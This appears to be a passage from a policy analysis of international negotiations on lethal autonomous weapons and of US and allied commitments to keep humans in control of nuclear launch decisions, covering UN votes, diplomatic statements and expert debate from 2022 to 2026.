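Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) blames the CCW's consensus rule for the lack of results since 2014 and accuses India, Israel, Russia and the United States of exploiting the rule. In the General Assembly, the UN's smallest members could outvote the same four countries.

The United States defended the GGE as the forum where every interested state takes part and delegations bring military, technical and legal experts. It argued that a separate process without the main military powers would produce competing sets of rules, and it "strongly opposed" any parallel initiative that might undermine the group.

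Earlier treaties support both sides. Governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions left the consensus forums and wrote their own conventions. Most countries now support these conventions, but on November 1, 2023, the United States abstained on the First Committee's resolutions about both. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated this way might also lack the countries with the most advanced weapons. It could still bind its members and stigmatize the weapons elsewhere, which would be more than the GGE had achieved.

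In October 2022 the United States joined a statement on autonomous weapons that Austria delivered on behalf of 70 states in the General Assembly's First Committee. The statement supported rules and limits but left open whether they should be binding, so both supporters and opponents of a treaty could sign it.

Resolutions followed each year from 2023.

| Year | First Committee (for–against–abstaining) | Votes for in the full Assembly | U.S. vote in committee |
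|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152 | For |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166 | For |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164 | Against |

The 2023 resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views and report on them. Storsve supported it because the report could help the GGE, but repeated that the United States would not accept a parallel process. Russia voted against it because it feared the resolution would move the subject out of Geneva. India also voted against it, and China and Israel abstained.

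The next year's resolution moved slightly closer to what Russia feared. It set up talks in New York in 2025 that were open to all states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. The United States still voted for the resolution. The talks were informal consultations with no power to draft a treaty.

On November 6, 2025, the United States and Russia voted against the third resolution, which called on the GGE to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". Russia singled out one paragraph for implying that the GGE's work should lead to negotiations. That paragraph passed by 135 votes to 5, with 13 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025*. The full Assembly adopted the resolution by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions.

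The new wording gave the United States something to object to, but its closest partners reacted differently. Before the vote, according to UN Transcripts, the United Kingdom read out a statement for 15 states that welcomed the resolution's support for the GGE and insisted that any negotiations take place within the CCW and not prejudge the outcome. This was essentially the American position in 2023. The United States did not join the statement, although all six countries that had written the Draft Articles with it did. This suggests that the change of administration mattered at least as much as the change of wording.

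### Geneva, November 2026

The GGE's mandate ran out in 2026, the year of Guterres's deadline. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that nearly 130 countries agreed in early September on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. This was progress after 12 years of discussion, because earlier sessions had failed to agree even on what the term meant. The agreement left the next step to the CCW's review conference, which met in Geneva from November 16.

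Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, describes what fifty states, including France, Germany, Italy and Brazil, had already said they wanted from the conference. They wanted a group of experts to negotiate for 25 days over three sessions and deliver a draft protocol by the end of 2027. The First Committee had also passed its fourth resolution on autonomous weapons that autumn, with 163 states in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

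The United States preferred to let each country set its own controls in line with international humanitarian law. In the weeks before the conference, the United States, Russia and Israel opposed any timetable for a binding instrument, as Bot Mutiny also reports.

Guterres urged the delegates by video to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). The talks ran through the last night and ended just before 5 a.m. on Saturday, November 21. The conference gave experts until 2028 to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument but did not decide whether it would be binding.

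Accounts differ on who was responsible for the weaker result. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), again drawing on the Guardian, blames Russia for the failure of the last session. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) blames opposition from both Russia and the United States. Russia may well have made the final objection, but the United States had also worked against a timetable for binding rules before the conference opened.

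The new mandate asks the GGE for an instrument and sets a deadline, while the earlier one asked only for "elements" of an instrument, so headlines about a collapse or a dead end go too far. The United States kept the CCW as the forum and consensus as the rule, both of which it had defended since Jenkins's time. Any of the convention's 128 parties can therefore still block the text in 2028.

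## What did the United States promise about human control of nuclear weapons?

The United States made a firmer promise about human control of nuclear weapons than of other weapons, for which it promised only "appropriate" human judgment. The fullest wording appears in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a paper that France, the United Kingdom and the United States wrote for that August's review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The three governments pledged to keep humans involved in, and in control of, "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons. They described this as long-standing policy.

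The U.S. Department of Defense made almost the same promise in October in its *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, the main public statement of American nuclear policy. The department said the United States would "in all cases" keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The promise follows a passage on accidental and unauthorised launches. Neither promise mentions AI, so both would apply equally to a simple automatic trigger.

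The Pentagon wrote the Review, but Jenkins took the promise to other countries. The draft Political Declaration she launched in February 2023, published in Inside Unmanned Systems, repeated the three governments' wording, and the only real change was from "we will" to "States should".

### What the wording covers

"Executing" covers the launch. After a president decides, officers must authenticate the order, pass it on and fire, and people must stay in control of the critical steps.

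"Informing" a president's decision could cover much more, including watching for missiles with satellites and radars, judging what a rival is preparing, and explaining the options. The texts do not specify which of these actions are "critical" or limit how much of the work AI may do.

Suppose software checks 1,000 heat signals a day for missile launches and mistakes only one in a million for an attack. It would still raise a false alarm about once every three years. Nobody has ever fired a nuclear missile at the United States, so every such alarm so far would have been false. The duty officer who confirms or rejects the alarm is involved, but he is in control only if he can examine the underlying data in the time he has. If he can't, the promise does not clearly forbid him from passing the alarm on anyway, and the President would then hear of an attack from someone who knows only what the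 software reported.

American commanders evidently think the promise allows considerable use of AI. The head of U.S. Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission and helped it interpret "vast data streams" (Kimball, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, 2026).

### In the loop and on the loop

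*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (Ford 2026) distinguishes a person "in the loop", who makes the final decision, from a person "on the loop", who supervises a machine that makes it. Christopher Ford performed the duties of Jenkins's post in 2020.

The difference matters most when nobody responds, because a weapon with a person in the loop does not fire without his approval, while one with a person only on the loop fires unless he stops it. A ship's crew may want its gun to keep firing at incoming missiles without further orders, but nobody should want a nuclear force to launch because no one intervened.

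The Soviet Union built something close to that. Its Perimeter system, also called "Dead Hand", would apparently launch the remaining arsenal if sensors confirmed nuclear strikes on Soviet territory and the system lost contact with the General Staff. Ford believes Russia still has it in service. The American promise rules out such a system for the United States.

Human review can also become a formality. Ford cites press reports that an operator using the Pentagon's Maven targeting system could sign off on 80 targets an hour, compared with 30 without it. That is 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes. Ford says he can't judge from outside whether Maven's operators are rubber-stamping its output or working better. The same doubt would apply to an officer checking a missile warning.

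### The exchange at Aspen

Jenkins discussed the promise on the July 2023 Aspen Security Forum panel. She called it one of the important parts of the Declaration, noted that Britain and France had already agreed to it, and said her department was working with other countries so that it could propose the idea again and win more support.

Anja Manuel had argued in the *Financial Times* for starting with a ban on AI in nuclear decisions. She called the idea that a country might win by letting its AI shoot first "totally terrifying". She reported that Chinese participants in unofficial talks led by John Allen, a former president of the Brookings Institution, had agreed to such a limit. She thought it was a small step, but one everybody could accept.

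David Sanger doubted that the Pentagon had gone that far, saying that people there were talking about humans on the loop, not necessarily in it. His account conflicts with the Posture Review unless his contacts were talking about other weapons. Mark Esper said that a human supervisor was enough for a ship's defensive gun, but that nuclear decisions needed a person in the loop. He still wanted AI to look for signs that an adversary was preparing a nuclear strike and to help identify an attack, because leaders would have little time.

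Sanger then said that if the adversary also uses AI to decide faster, a leader has less time to think, even if he still makes the final decision. He asked how Jenkins would get an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear decisions. She hoped to raise the matter among the five nuclear-weapon states that the NPT recognises (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France), as National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan had suggested that June. She admitted that nobody could yet verify such an agreement, but did not address his point about time.

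According to the Posture Review, American forces are meant to survive a first attack, so a president does not have to fire before the enemy's warheads land. The Pentagon expected time for "full deliberation" in the most plausible scenarios, although it kept the ability to launch during an attack. But a rival with less confidence in its own forces might still rush to launch. Kimball warns that AI could make this worse by helping one country track another's missiles and submarines, which would give the country being tracked a reason to strike first in a crisis.

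### Why the clause left the Declaration

Jenkins was still defending the nuclear clause in September 2023, on the sidelines of the UN General Assembly. She said in VOA's *The Road to Responsible AI in the Military Arena* that countries should adopt it "even if they don't have nuclear weapons", because each additional country made it more of "a real norm for all countries".

By early November, the declaration no longer included the commitment on human control of nuclear weapons. The revised text, which AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023) reproduces, does not mention nuclear weapons. The commentary by Steene and Jenks does not explain the omission.

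Depp (2024), an outside analyst, gives the best available explanation in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*. According to Depp, many signatories were reluctant to legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing to constrain them. A government that wants to abolish these weapons may not want to endorse a rule for using them properly. If Depp is right, Jenkins's appeal to countries without nuclear weapons met opposition from those same countries.

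The loss did little practical damage, because the only nuclear-armed states to endorse the Declaration were the three that had made the promise in 2022, and they remained committed to it. Depp wanted Washington to pursue the clause among the five nuclear-weapon states, and to seek similar commitments from India, Pakistan and Israel.

### Asking China and Russia

Mallory Stewart, who ran the arms control bureau under Jenkins, led talks with China on November 6, 2023, the first in several years. In *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control*, an interview with Kimball and Giacomo (2024), she called the meeting constructive but said the Chinese had brought no proposals. They had also not taken up even a modest American offer on advance notice of missile tests.

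Two of Stewart's deputies then made the request in public. In May 2024, a journalist asked one of them, Paul Dean, about human control of fast-moving cyber operations, and his answer turned to nuclear weapons. "We would never defer a decision on nuclear employment to AI," he said, and he invited China and Russia to make a similar statement (U.S. State Department, *Digital Press Briefing with Paul Dean*, 2024). His statement covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is less than the 2022 text covers.

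Alexandra Bell returned to the full wording in Geneva that July. In *Remarks at NPT PrepCom Side Event on Technological Complexity and Nuclear Reduction* (Bell, 2024), she called it a "clear red line" and said the United States had encouraged China and Russia to adopt it too. Sullivan had included keeping a human in the loop in a list of proposals for the five powers, along with crisis channels, notice of missile launches and openness about nuclear policy. The five had not reached consensus on moving forward with them.

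The clause appeared again in September 2024, in the Blueprint for Action from the REAIM summit in Seoul. In Fortune's (2024) abridged quotation, the text called for human control and involvement in "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons. China did not endorse the Blueprint. According to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*, the White House had already disclosed that Beijing was refusing such a commitment.

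Two months later, on November 16, 2024, China accepted a shorter promise. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that there must be "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The statement left out the words "informing" and "executing". Xi may have been able to agree because it did not cover how China runs its warning systems. He may also have preferred a statement between two leaders to a text that American allies had helped to shape.

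The White House led summit diplomacy with China, and there is little public evidence that Jenkins helped negotiate either this statement or the Blueprint. But she and her staff had argued for the same idea for almost two years.

### Is a promise about the decision enough?

Ford calls the Biden–Xi statement "low-hanging fruit" because the power to start a nuclear war is the last thing a leader would hand to a computer. He expects AI to matter more in advising leaders.

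Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, warned in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026) that the worst dangers may come from AI that speeds up decisions and shapes "what commanders believe to be true". A president misled by software could keep the promise of human control and still start a war by mistake. Foreign inspectors also could not tell if a president had let the software decide.

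The promise also does not cover the use of AI in conventional war, which worries Ford most. An AI planning ordinary air strikes might choose a command centre because destroying it would cripple the enemy's army. If the centre also controlled nuclear forces, the enemy might conclude that it had to use its nuclear weapons or lose them, even though only humans had authority over nuclear weapons.

Defenders of the promise can reply that a shared minimum requires few concessions and gives diplomats something to build on. Shanahan himself calls the Biden–Xi agreement "an important starting point". Bell thought joint commitments could reassure other states about how a country was adopting the technology. Weak verification also matters less here than it would for autonomous drones, because a leader would gain very little in peacetime by secretly giving up control of his own arsenal.

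Ford argues that full autonomy might have "some logic" once an all-out nuclear war has begun, because the task then is to destroy the enemy's remaining weapons as fast as possible. He admits that this would hardly fit the Biden–Xi statement. It would also break the Posture Review's promise to keep a human in the loop "in all cases".

### From Congress to the UN

Congress put part of the promise into law in 2024. Kimball reports that the legislation makes it U.S. policy that AI must not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in executing a president's decisions. That wording covers carrying out a launch order but not the information that leads a president to give one.

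The next year, the UN General Assembly took up the subject in a resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that such systems will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves. The preamble quotes Biden and Xi's statement.

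The United States voted against the resolution, which the General Assembly adopted on December 1, 2025, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. According to RSIS (2026), Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea also voted no, while China, India and Pakistan abstained.

France, speaking also for Britain and the United States, had explained their position in the First Committee on October 31. Their only stated objection was that the text "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. In the next sentence, the three governments repeated their 2022 promise in full.

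Klare connects the American vote with President Trump's wish to win a "race" for dominance in AI. That can't be the whole explanation, because Britain and France voted the same way. The resolution also went further than the promise by calling for oversight of whole systems, not only of critical actions. It invited governments to tell international forums how they were doing this, a kind of scrutiny that nuclear-armed states rarely welcome, whoever is in office.

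The Trump administration renewed the promise in its report to the 2026 NPT review conference, undertaking to keep a human in the loop for "informing and executing" the President's decisions, again "in all cases". In its own report that May, Russia said that human involvement and judgment played "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces. Kimball quotes both statements. Russia's wording is looser but is roughly the kind of statement Dean had asked for two years earlier. The conference ended without an agreed outcome.

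### What experts want added

Kimball calls keeping a human in the loop necessary but "clearly insufficient". He wants nuclear-armed states to keep AI used for early warning physically disconnected from the authority to launch, and to report on their use of AI to a standing group of experts. He would also bar AI from choosing targets for nuclear war plans or devising new plans during a war.

Ford disagrees with Kimball on this last point. A president facing an attack warning may have only minutes to choose from a few prepared strikes. If he wanted to spare a city or add a base to the targets, his staff might not be able to redo the plan in time. Well-designed AI could offer him alternatives and estimate how many civilians each would kill. Kimball fears that a president under such pressure would trust the machine's list instead of his own judgment. Both arguments depend on the shortage of time,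 since a president with an hour to think would need the tool less and could question it more easily.

The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026), adopted in July, addresses the shortage. Its measures include lowering alert levels, extending decision time and giving up plans to launch on warning of an attack. These would do more to meet Sanger's objection than another promise about who decides, but they would also require changes to nuclear forces, which governments have found much harder to agree on than statements.

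### Trump and Xi in Shenzhen

On November 20, 2026, after Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a broader understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions involving "SI", the administration's term for advanced AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026) reports that he counted it among the trip's major achievements. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him telling CNBC that such systems "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

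China's account was more general. It called on the two countries to keep AI "always under human control", according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026). In *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Voice of America (2026) found no written statement from after the talks that included Bessent's version.

Bessent's wording would cover far more than nuclear weapons, but it is less exact than the 2022 promise. He did not define a "major" action, and a human can be involved in a decision without controlling it. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that a week later neither government had explained how the understanding would work. Shanahan had hoped in September that Trump and Xi would begin to turn the 2024 principle into concrete measures. Bessent instead described another principle, and this time the two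 governments had not published it in matching words.
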